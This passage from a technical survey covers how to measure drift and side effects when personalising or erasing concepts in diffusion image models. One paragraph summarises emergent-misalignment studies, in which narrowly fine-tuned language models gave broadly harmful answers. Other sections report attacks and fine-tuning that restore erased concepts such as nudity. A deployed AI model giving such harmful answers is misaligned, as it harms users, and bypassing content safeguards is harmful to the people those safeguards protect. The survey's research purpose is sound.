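Local drift is the change in concepts close to the subject. For each subject, Laria and colleagues generated 1,000 images from ten near-synonyms, such as "hound" and "puppy" for the dog. These images changed more than those for random prompts, and the dogs showed fewer breeds and camera angles. The overlap formula predicts this. Erasure researchers often check only nearby concepts, but the other tests show that this can miss damage further away.

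### Correcting the drift

The obvious remedy is to use more images for the prior-preservation loss, but Laria and colleagues found that this soon stops helping. Accuracy on CIFAR10 was 63.2% with none, 76.1% with 50 and 77.1% with 2,000, compared with 81.6% for the base model. They propose changing the target instead. In the notation used for DreamBooth, their drift-correction loss is essentially

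$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x^{\text{pr}}_{t'},t',c^{\text{pr}})-\epsilon_\theta(x^{\text{pr}}_{t'},t',c^{\text{pr}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

where $\theta^*$ are the frozen weights of the base model and $\lambda$ is 10. The pictures and captions in the second term are the same as before, for instance generated dogs with the caption "a dog". The prior-preservation loss trains the model to predict the noise that the program added to these pictures. Drift correction trains it to make the same prediction as the base model.

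Suppose the program added noise of 0.5 at one point of a picture and the base model predicts 0.3. The prior-preservation loss then pulls the new model towards 0.5, although 0.3 may be the best guess from the noisy picture. With only 200 pictures, these pulls don't average out perfectly, and the model partly learns the pictures themselves. The drift-correction term is zero while the new model predicts 0.3 and pulls it back if it moves away. This term also penalises the squared difference between old and new predictions, which is the quantity in the bound, but only for one class of images.

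The results for DreamBooth, with and without the correction, were:

| Measure | Base model | DreamBooth | With drift correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 accuracy | 81.6% | 75.9% | 81.0% |
| Worst class drop, CIFAR10 | – | 32.4 points | 14.0 points |
| Worst class drop, STL10 | – | 18.6 points | 4.4 points |
| Color Drift Index | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| KID | 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.27 |
| Likeness to the subject (DINO) | – | 0.424 | 0.428 |
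| Match with the prompt (CLIP-T) | – | 0.790 | 0.780 |

The correction removed most of the loss in accuracy and left the subject almost unaffected. Laria and colleagues write that accuracy generally stayed within 1% of the base model's. This is true of five of the seven datasets, but accuracy was about two points lower on Food and Aircraft. The worst class on Flowers still lost 42 points while the average lost less than one, which again suggests that five images per class are too few. In a user study, 24 people saw a picture from the base model and chose which of two others resembled it more. They chose the drift-corrected one in 66% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

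Surprisingly, pictures of dogs also protect the model's images of beaches and chairs. The overlap formula offers an explanation: a weight change that disturbs beaches often disturbs ordinary dogs too, and the correction term penalises the change for disturbing the dogs. The method needs a second prediction, from the base model, for each dog picture. With a LoRA, the program can get this prediction by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't need another copy of the model in memory.

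Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Preserve and Personalize*, add a penalty on the weight change itself:

$$\lambda\sum_i(\theta'_i-\theta_i)^2$$

The paper illustrates this with a toy model that had learned five clusters of points and then had to learn a sixth. Ordinary training destroyed the original clusters. Adding the prior-preservation loss partly saved the one cluster it covered, and the penalty preserved all five better. The paper also proves that the usual losses can't guarantee preservation. The proof assumes that training continues until the model reproduces only the new data. Real DreamBooth runs stop long before that, so the proof doesn't show how much drift to expect in practice.

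On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the penalty raised DreamBooth's DINO score from 0.603 to 0.639 and its CLIP-T score from 0.279 to 0.298. It also more than halved the training time, because it needs no generated pictures. Both scores come from images of the subject, so they are weak evidence about other prompts. Drift correction has better evidence on other prompts, though the project page of Laria and colleagues lists the paper as under review.

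### Newer image models and language models

Laria and colleagues repeated the same-seed comparison with DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 Dev and Sana, another transformer-based generator. All three shifted in much the same way as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the U-Net is probably not the cause. However, the comparison can't distinguish harmless changes from damage. The classification and colour results apply only to Stable Diffusion 1.5, so anyone who trains a newer model would need to measure its drift directly.

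In language models, narrow fine-tuning can produce broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content. The paper also found a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning, and removing them throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Zhang,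 Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the damage varies between questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that even a rank-one adapter can cause the effect, which fits the calculation for $b\,a^{\top}$. It also reports that the scores depend heavily on the judge and the threshold, and that researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely. The drift in image models looks less organised, with lost accuracy and shifted colours but no common theme like harmful intent.

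### A test for unrelated prompts

1. Before training, generate reference images with the base model and record the prompts, seeds and settings. Repeat a few of them to confirm that the same seed gives the same picture on that machine.
2. Choose most of the prompts at random from what users are likely to request. Add separate groups for the subject's class and its synonyms, for things that appear in the background of the photographs, and for the empty prompt.
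3. Run the changed model with the same prompts, seeds and settings. Sort the pairs of pictures by similarity and look at the least similar ones, because an average can hide them. If 1% of the prompts fall from a similarity of 0.9 to 0.4, the average falls by only 0.005.
4. Generate another set of images from the base model with different seeds, as a control for measures such as FID. In the tests by Laria and colleagues, FID averaged 46 after DreamBooth, but it was already 31 between two sets from the unchanged model.
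5. Test a range of classes and report the worst one beside the average. If the true accuracy for a class is 80%, the typical error of the measurement is 18 points with five images and 6 points with 50. Test the worst classes again with new images, since one class out of a hundred will often look bad by chance.
6. If the drift is too large, train again with drift correction or for fewer steps. With a LoRA, it may be enough to load the adapter only when the prompt contains the subject's identifier.

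The number of random prompts depends on how rare a fault the test should find. If a fault affects a share $p$ of prompts, a random sample of $n$ prompts misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

$$1-(1-p)^n\ge0.95,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A tester needs 299 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of prompts, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1%. If a fault affects a small share $p$ of prompts, the number needed is about $3/p$. By the same rule, if a tester finds no fault in 10,000 random prompts, the true share is probably below 0.03%.

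This calculation assumes that every picture for an affected prompt shows the fault and that the tester notices it. If only half of those pictures show it, the test needs 598 prompts instead of 299. At ten seconds per pair, looking through 299 pairs of pictures takes 50 minutes, while 2,995 pairs take more than eight hours, so larger tests need an automatic measure to select the pairs worth looking at.

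Random prompts are also an inefficient way to find a fault confined to one topic. Suppose training has spoiled 40% of waterfall pictures, and one request in a thousand asks for a waterfall. The fault then affects 0.04% of requests, and a random test needs 7,488 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled picture. Six waterfall prompts would give about the same chance.

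## Checking what an erasure damaged

Comparing pictures from the same seed before and after a weight change works for an erased model too, but here some pictures are supposed to change. Erasing "cat" should also remove kittens and leave tigers alone, so a tester has to decide in advance which changes count as damage. Researchers have found five kinds:

- **Lost neighbours.** The model can no longer draw something related to the target. In an example from *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erasing koalas also spoiled tree kangaroos.
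- **Leaking attributes.** A property moves to the wrong object. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, show a model with "bench" erased that draws a wooden bird when the prompt asks for a wooden bench and a bird.
- **Weaker composition.** The model leaves out one of two objects, draws the wrong number, or puts them in the wrong place.
- **Lower image quality.** Bodies are misshapen, objects are cropped, or the picture lacks sharpness.
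- **Less variety.** Different seeds give the same background or pose.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, so the figures below may not hold for newer transformers such as FLUX.

### Why FID can miss the damage

Many erasure papers report FID on ordinary captions as their main check for side effects. FID compares the embeddings of generated images and real photographs, using their means $m_g$ and $m_r$ and their covariances $C_g$ and $C_r$, which describe how the numbers in an embedding vary together:

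$$\text{FID}=\|m_g-m_r\|^2+\text{tr}\big(C_g+C_r-2(C_gC_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

The formula for FID does not include the prompts. If a model produced exactly the same pictures as before but for the wrong prompts, its FID would not change.

Damage to a few concepts also gets lost in the average. Suppose a share $p$ of the images moves by $\delta$ on average. The mean then moves by $p\,\delta$, and the first term of the FID changes by

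$$2p\,\delta^{\top}(m_g-m_r)+p^2\|\delta\|^2$$

Both parts are small when $p$ is small, and the first can be negative, so damage can improve the score. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that erasing celebrities with MACE improved FID from 13.2 to 13.0, while the share of images that correctly showed concepts close to the target fell from 48% to 24%.

FID does reveal a general collapse, but a good score says little about particular concepts or about whether images match their prompts.

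### Neighbours of the erased concept

EraseBench, the benchmark from *Erasing More Than Intended?*, contains over 100 concepts in four groups. It pairs objects with others that look similar ("cat" and "tiger"), artists with others of similar style, members of one category with each other ("goldfish" and "guppy"), and words that often occur together ("sun" and "moon"). The researchers erased one concept at a time with five methods and generated ten images for each of more than ten prompts per concept. CLIP then checked whether the images showed what the prompt named:

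| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

The first column should be low and the others high. The damage was greatest for artists, probably because painting styles share more features than objects do. UCE preserved neighbours best but left many of the erased objects recognisable.

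The researchers also measured image quality, which recognition tests do not capture. They used a network trained on human feedback to score images for visible distortions, with higher scores for cleaner images. Erasing "cat" with UCE lowered the score for similar concepts from 87.7 to 72.4, close to the scores after MACE (73.5) and AdvUnlearn (74.6). Tigers generated after the UCE erasure were still recognisable but looked worse. Eleven people who compared pairs of images also preferred the base model to UCE for overall quality and for fewer distortions.

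Someone has to choose the neighbours for such a test, and people tend to think of obvious ones. Moon and colleagues instead searched WordNet, a large database of English words, for the 100 entries that CLIP rates as closest to each target. Their benchmark covers seven methods and 33 targets: ten celebrities, ten artists, ten characters or other protected properties, and three kinds of unsafe content. After they erased Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, models had trouble drawing bananas and lemons:

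| Prompt | No erasure | UCE | MACE | ESD | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Banana | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lemon | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each figure is the share of ten images that showed the named thing, so UCE's loss of two banana images could be chance, but Receler's loss of seven is too large to be. Averaged over all targets, the base model drew 59% of the neighbours correctly, compared with 54% after UCE, 53% after Concept Ablation and 26% after ESD.

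UnlearnCanvas, an earlier benchmark, uses a dataset of stylised images to test the erasure of styles and objects. According to Moon and colleagues, it measures removal, general quality, resistance to attacks and efficiency. They list no test in it for whether erasing a concept also erases closely related ones.

Saha and colleagues found heavier losses with their Side Effect Evaluation. They took 79 everyday objects and combined each with sizes, colours and materials, which gave 5,056 prompts such as "small red wooden car". The objects also belong to 11 broader classes, such as vehicles. If the target is "car", then "red car" should disappear too, while "bus", "red bus" and "fork" should stay. They generated four images per prompt, and CLIP judged the results for six methods:

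| Method | Should be gone | Should remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |

Three other recognition models gave similar figures. Accuracy was lowest for concepts close to the target. However, an average loss of 25 to 39 percentage points over so many objects is hard to reconcile with UCE's original test, where erasing one of ten object classes did not harm the other nine. The added colours and materials may make the prompts more sensitive to erasure, since many of the concepts to keep share an attribute with the target. The paper is also inconsistent. According to its limitations section, the study excludes fine-tuning methods, but its tables include ESD and AdvUnlearn. The ranking of methods is probably more reliable than the size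 of the losses.

### Leaking attributes and weaker composition

To measure leakage, Saha and colleagues gave models with "couch" erased prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" and checked whether the plant was blue. In the base model, the first object's attribute appeared on the second object in 35% of images. After erasure, this rose to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM). The models' attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image responds to each word, suggest how this happens. When "bench" was erased and the prompt included a wooden bench and a bird, the response to "wooden" moved from where the bench would be to the bird.

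Some of this leakage may be unavoidable. The prompt still contains "blue", and once the couch is gone, the plant is the only named object that can take the colour. Running the base model on the same prompt without the word "couch" would show how much leakage a missing object causes by itself, but the study compared the models only on the full prompt.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, avoided this problem by excluding prompts that name the erased concept. They tested 16 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". One benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, scores eight skills, including colours, textures, positions and numbers. Another, GenEval, checks simpler requests, such as two named objects or a given number of one object. A selection of the results:

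| Method | Nudity removed | Eight skills, mean | 2D positions | Two objects | Counting | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.321 | 0.117 | 0.351 | 0.281 | 17.9 |
| SPM | 59.0% | 0.322 | 0.125 | 0.323 | 0.309 | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.092 | 0.268 | 0.288 | 18.2 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 0.080 | 0.343 | 0.291 | 18.3 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.287 | 0.086 | 0.240 | 0.209 | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.267 | 0.056 | 0.242 | 0.231 | 18.8 |
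| ADV | 100% | 0.203 | 0.052 | 0.199 | 0.259 | 18.5 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 73.1 |

FID can miss a lot of damage. ADV, which appears to be AdvUnlearn under a shorter name, has an FID within 0.6 of the base model's, but its average over the eight skills fell by 37%, and it generated both requested objects in 20% of cases, down from 35%. FID rose dramatically only for models that had collapsed almost completely, such as EraseDiff's.

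Performance on positions fell most, by an average of 41% across all the methods, compared with 29% for colours, 23% for numbers and 10% for shapes. A few collapsed models inflate these averages. The base model was also already poor at some of the tasks. It succeeded in only 3.3% of cases on GenEval's own position test, so ESD's 31% decline there amounts to about one image in a hundred.

There is much less evidence on variety. Komaei Koma and colleagues did not measure it, but they noticed in sample images that two methods, SalUn and Scissorhands, kept producing the same plain backgrounds, such as brick walls. EraseDiff tended to put a generic figure in the centre whatever the prompt said about positions. FID measures variety only roughly, because a model that always draws the same dog, the same beach and the same chair still produces a varied set of pictures across many captions.

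### Is the trade-off inherent?

These studies all report a trade-off between removing the target and preserving everything else. In the rankings by Moon and colleagues, UCE came first for preserving related concepts but sixth of seven for removal. Receler came first for removal but last for keeping the other objects in a prompt that names the target. EraseBench also tested protecting neighbours explicitly, by adding animals such as tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to preserve when erasing "cat". As the list grew, images of the neighbours improved, but cats gradually reappeared. The worked example for UCE showed the same trade-off.

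But this conflict doesn't explain all the damage, because methods that removed less of their target often didn't preserve more of everything else. MACE removed less nudity than ACE or UCE but harmed composition more. In the Side Effect Evaluation, SPM was the worst of the six methods both at removing targets and at preserving other concepts. Part of the damage must therefore come from particular methods or their settings. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a "consistent trade-off" in their abstract but also call the loss of composition "neither uniform nor inevitable", and their own table supports the second description better.

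ACE comes closest to avoiding the trade-off. It removed 99.5% of nudity and left the average over the eight skills unchanged, but its score for 2D positions fell by 31%. When the researchers removed the nudity from the nude prompts, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man", ACE's images matched the new prompts 15% less well than the base model's.

UCE's good result is less certain, because a method can look harmless when it has changed too little. UCE removed 93.5% of nudity in this test, but when Moon and colleagues tested it with their own prompts for three kinds of unsafe content, it reduced the share of unsafe images only from 65% to 60%.

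Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *SELECT*, argue that a better anchor concept can ease the trade-off. They erased ten concepts with five types of anchor, keeping the erasure algorithm and its settings the same. For each anchor, they measured how far the model's response fell for the target, for its neighbours and for random unrelated concepts:

| Type of anchor | Example for "cat" | Target | Neighbours | Unrelated |
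|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the target | kitten | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Similar in appearance | tiger | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| General or empty | animal | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Sibling | rabbit | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Unrelated | airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The percentages for the target look small because similarity scores never fall close to zero. In another test in the paper, the CLIP score for "cat" dropped only from 27.7 to 21.0 when no cats remained.

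A sibling anchor belongs to the same category as the target but lacks its defining features. Compared with a general anchor, it weakened the target a fifth more and damaged neighbours about a tenth less. An unrelated anchor weakened the target even more but did twice as much damage to neighbours. Choosing siblings therefore reduces the trade-off between erasing the target and preserving its neighbours, but doesn't remove it.

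The SELECT method automates this choice. A language model generates candidate siblings, and a second model discards those that it associates with the same words as the target, as "blood" is associated with "wound". A third check ranks the remaining candidates by how natural the prompts sound with the new word. SELECT uses the best candidate as the anchor and preserves the next best. To erase "cat", it used "dog" as the anchor and preserved raccoons, lions, tigers, bears and wolves.

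Zhang and colleagues compared SELECT with fixed anchors such as "ground" for objects or "a person" for celebrities. In each cell, the result for the fixed anchor comes first and SELECT's second:

| Test | Target remaining | Preservation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine objects, SPEED | 35.6% → 0.5% | 91.6% → 92.5% of neighbours | – |
| 100 celebrities, SPEED | 24.2% → 12.7% | 89.3% → 88.7% of others | 8.4 → 7.7 |
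| 100 celebrities, MACE | 2.5% → 1.6% | 79.0% → 76.9% of others | 9.8 → 7.6 |
| 100 artists, SPEED | CLIP 26.9 → 25.7 | CLIP 28.6 → 27.8 for others | 13.6 → 15.1 |
| Nudity, SPEED | 75 → 15 detections | CLIP 30.3 → 28.3 on captions | 25.8 → 31.6 |
| Nudity, MACE | 80 → 33 detections | CLIP 29.7 → 29.1 on captions | 9.2 → 14.3 |

For artists and nudity, SELECT made the usual trade-off, removing more and preserving less. The result for celebrities with SPEED is better, because half as many erased people were still recognised and hardly anything else was lost.

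The gain was largest for objects, but the versions compared in that test also differed in what they protected. SELECT protected the target's neighbours, while the fixed-anchor versions protected random things such as a piano and a toaster. It is unclear from the paper whether the test used different neighbours from those on SELECT's preserve list. The fixed anchors already preserved 92% of the neighbours, so almost all of the improvement was in removal.

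EraseBench had less success with anchors. Replacing Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat with "Internet meme" brought no consistent improvement in other concepts. Both anchors are broad categories that include the target, so this does not contradict the results for siblings. In the main EraseBench test, methods that need an anchor used an empty one, so UCE and MACE might do somewhat better there with a well-chosen sibling.

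### Local damage and widespread damage

A model that can no longer draw tigers has a distributional fault in the sense used by Prasad and colleagues, but this fault need not affect many requests. Let $N$ be the set of prompts that an erasure damages, and $p(N)$ their share of all requests. If other prompts give the same range of images as before, the total variation distance between the old and new output distributions, which is the most by which the probability of any kind of image can change, satisfies

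$$\text{TV}(p_{\theta'},\,p_\theta)\le p(N)$$

If one request in 200 concerns a neighbour of the erased concept, damage to those neighbours changes the overall distribution by at most 0.5%. A practical check measures how far the damage extends beyond them.

Erasing a single object or character seems to cause mostly local damage. With sibling anchors, neighbouring concepts lost about eight times as much as random unrelated ones. Saha and colleagues also found the lowest accuracy near the target. Here "near" means close in the model's internal representation, so erasing Pikachu can affect a lemon.

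Several methods for removing nudity, by contrast, also damaged prompts about bananas and dogs, which have no obvious connection to it. Moon and colleagues show that the damage from a single method can depend heavily on the target. They used a network trained on human preferences to rate how well images match 30,000 ordinary captions. The base model scored 0.17. On average, MACE scored 0.01 after erasing a celebrity and −1.40 after erasing unsafe content, while UCE stayed at about 0.2 in both cases. A likely reason is that nudity overlaps with everything the model has learned about people, so a strong edit affects many more prompts than an edit to one person's name.

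Erasure can therefore cause widespread damage, but whether it does depends on the target and the method.

The studies may still underestimate damage to concepts that seem unrelated to the erased one. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, criticise earlier work for choosing test concepts on the assumption that erasure damages only similar ones. They propose erasing each concept in a set separately, then generating images of all the others, to produce a complete table of the damage each erasure causes. With 50 concepts, this requires 50 edited models and 2,500 combinations, so it suits research better than a routine check of one model.

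### A minimal test set

Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues' *eval-unlearn* (2026) provides a library with 12 erasure methods and nine measures, including FID, CLIP score and TIFA, which uses questions about an image to check whether it follows the prompt. The built-in methods use Stable Diffusion 1.4, but users can load other models. The tester still has to choose suitable neighbours and add checks for leakage and variety.

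The following set needs about 1,500 images from each model, which is enough to find serious damage. Rarer faults need the larger samples calculated for added subjects.

1. **Neighbours:** choose 20 concepts and generate 20 images of each. Include things that look like the target, belong to the same category, often appear with it, or merely share its colour or shape. Keep at least half of them off the method's preserve list.
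2. **Unrelated requests:** generate one image for each of 300 prompts chosen at random from what users are likely to ask for.
3. **Composition:** use 100 prompts without the target that ask for two objects, particular colours, a number of objects or a position, with four images each. Make sure the base model can do each task reasonably often.
4. **Leakage:** use 50 prompts that give the target an attribute and also name another object, with four images each. Run the base model on the same prompts without the target's name as an extra control.
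5. **Variety:** generate ten images for each of 20 ordinary prompts and measure how much the images for the same prompt differ, for instance with LPIPS.

As in the test for an added subject, both models should use the same seeds, and someone should look at the images from the worst prompts. If the target is nudity, the neighbours should include the same scenes with clothed people. Each group should have its own results, and these should always appear with the removal rate, because a model in which the erasure barely worked will pass every one of these tests.

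## Checking whether the concept is gone and stays gone

Researchers normally measure the removal rate with prompts that name the target or tend to produce it. If a model with "dog" erased produces an empty lawn for "a photo of a dog", the erasure counts as successful. But a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture for a meaningless prompt such as "asdf hjasfk", so the empty lawn shows only that this prompt no longer produces a dog. Other inputs might still produce one, and later training might make the original prompt work again.

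### Making a concept unlikely or blocking the way to it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways an erasure can work. Bayes' rule, which ESD's derivation also uses, makes the difference clear:

$$\nabla\log p(x\mid c)=\nabla\log p(x)+\nabla\log p(c\mid x)$$

The term with $p(x)$ describes which images are likely under the model, whatever the prompt. The term with $p(c\mid x)$ pulls generation towards images that fit the prompt.

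- **Destruction-based removal** makes images of the concept unlikely and leaves the pull of the prompt intact. The prompt "dog" still steers towards dogs, and the model ends up with something nearby that it can draw.
- **Guidance-based avoidance** disrupts the pull. Dogs remain likely images, but the word "dog" no longer leads to them, so a different input may.

Lu and colleagues count both ESD and UCE as avoidance. ESD's training loss applies only to the prompt that names the concept, although its derivation starts by making the concept's images less probable, which suggests destruction.

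They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing ten objects and three painting styles. Besides UCE and the two variants of ESD, these were:

- RECE, which repeats a calculated edit like UCE's to catch what the previous round missed;
- STEREO, which trains against inputs that still produce the concept;
- task vectors, which fine-tune the model to draw the concept more often and then apply the opposite weight change;
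- gradient ascent, which directly raises the training loss on the concept.

Their tests look for remaining knowledge in four ways. One learns a new embedding for the concept by textual inversion. Another supplies visual context, such as a picture with a hole in it or an image that the base model has begun and the erased model has to finish. A third adds extra noise during generation, so that the process explores more possibilities. The last follows what appears in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target, and in the last column how often it recognised unrelated concepts:

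| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Image begun by the base model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
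| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods appear to erase the concept. The other tests show clear differences between them, and the methods that leave the least of the concept behind also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. Some of the scores for gradient ascent and STEREO may therefore be low partly because the model has become worse at generating images in general.

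The boundary between the two types is not sharp. The base model ran only the first 5 of 50 steps for the images it began in the table. When it ran the first 10, recognition rose from 3.2% to 21.2% for the model erased with STEREO, but only from 1.1% to 3.2% for the one erased with gradient ascent. The model erased with task vectors resisted learned embeddings but still filled a hole in Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably.

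The classifier results for such filled-in pictures, between 62% and 69% for all seven methods, are of limited use because the classifier processed the whole picture, including the part that the model had not generated. CLIP scores for the filled area alone are a better guide. They fell from 29.5 in the base model to 22.7 after STEREO, but only to 26.9 after UCE.

In the noise test, Lu and colleagues generated several images per prompt and kept the one closest to the concept, which inflates the figures in the table. But switching to a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step also gave recognition rates of 13% for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x. A developer who tests an erasure with only one sampler could therefore miss that the model can still generate the concept.

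As the erasures grew stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent replacement for the concept. ESD produced a mixture of images similar to those the model generates without a prompt. This fits the proposed distinction, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that an avoidance method can also produce a consistent replacement.

### Inputs other than text

Many people use image generators with more than a typed prompt. They load embeddings that someone has trained for a subject, or start from an existing picture that they want to edit. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested ESD, UCE and Receler with such inputs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and cats, and used an object detector to measure how often the concept appeared:

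| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Embedding learned on the base model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent from a picture, calculated with the base model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent from a picture, calculated with the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The base model produced the concept for 96.1% of text prompts. For the last two rows, a program works backward from a picture of the concept to find starting noise from which the model should reproduce it, here with an empty prompt. Image-editing software often uses the same technique.

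Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods break the link between text and image without fully erasing the concept. The results with learned embeddings support this, but the last row is weak evidence. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, running the same model backwards from a picture to noise and then forwards again approximately returns the original picture. Even a model never trained on airplanes might reproduce an airplane, because the starting noise already contains the information. The figures in that row show that an erased model can still be used to edit pictures of the concept, which may matter to a developer, but they don't show how much of the concept the model retains.

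Learned embeddings have a milder version of the same problem because they carry information from the pictures used to train them. Repeating the test with a concept the base model had never seen would be a useful control.

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE. Partway through generation, it uses attention maps to find where the concept is forming and replaces that area with noise. In the hardest test (the last row of the table), IRECE reduced the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. Because IRECE acts at inference time, it protects a service only if the operator runs it.

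Attacks that use inputs designed to make an erased model produce the concept also often work. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), success rates averaged over five attacks ranged from 24% to 61% across nine erasure methods.

### When ordinary fine-tuning brings a concept back

All these tests leave the erased model's weights unchanged. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that erased concepts often return when someone trains the model further for an innocent purpose. They call this "concept resurgence". Developers often update models with such training, and anyone who downloads the weights can do it too.

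They tested seven methods: ESD, SDD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff. SalUn and Scissorhands first identify the weights that matter most for the target and then fine-tune those. EraseDiff has a similar aim to ESD but uses a nested optimisation. Each method had four tasks:

- **Celebrities:** erase 100 people. A face-recognition program checks whether portraits still show them.
- **A protected character:** erase Iron Man. A model that can answer questions about images checks whether he appears.
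- **Objects:** erase automobiles, ships and birds together. CLIP judges the results.
- **Unsafe content:** erase self-harm, hate, violence and harassment. A classifier called Q16 judges images made from I2P prompts that had produced inappropriate images at least 70% of the time.

After each erasure, they fine-tuned the model on harmless pictures of the same general kind. For the celebrity task, these were pictures of ten people who were not among the 100. The objects included trout, roses and lobsters, and the characters included Gandalf and SpongeBob. For unsafe content, they used I2P prompts that had never produced an inappropriate image. The results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, before and after this fine-tuning, were:

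| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
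| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

(SDD has no result for unsafe content because its erasure left the model unable to produce proper images of anything.)

Fine-tuning undid most of the erasure by ESD, EraseDiff and Scissorhands in three of the four tasks. Iron Man returned less often, but the margins of error for that task are wide (17 percentage points for MACE). Some results reflect a failed erasure more than a resurgence. After SalUn, for instance, the model still drew the objects 83% of the time, so fine-tuning had little to restore.

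UCE held up best, but it had removed little unsafe content to begin with, so the small rise from 64.9% to 67.0% doesn't show whether its erasure lasts. Damage to the model could also explain the celebrity result, though Suriyakumar and colleagues found evidence against this in smaller tests. In the earlier comparison of calculated edits, erasing 100 celebrities with UCE left a model that could hardly draw anyone else, and such a model has little ability to recover. Erasing only five or ten does far less damage, and fine-tuning afterward still brought recognition to at most 0.4%. UCE also got a harder test than the other methods. Training a LoRA after UCE brought nothing back, so they trained all the weights instead.

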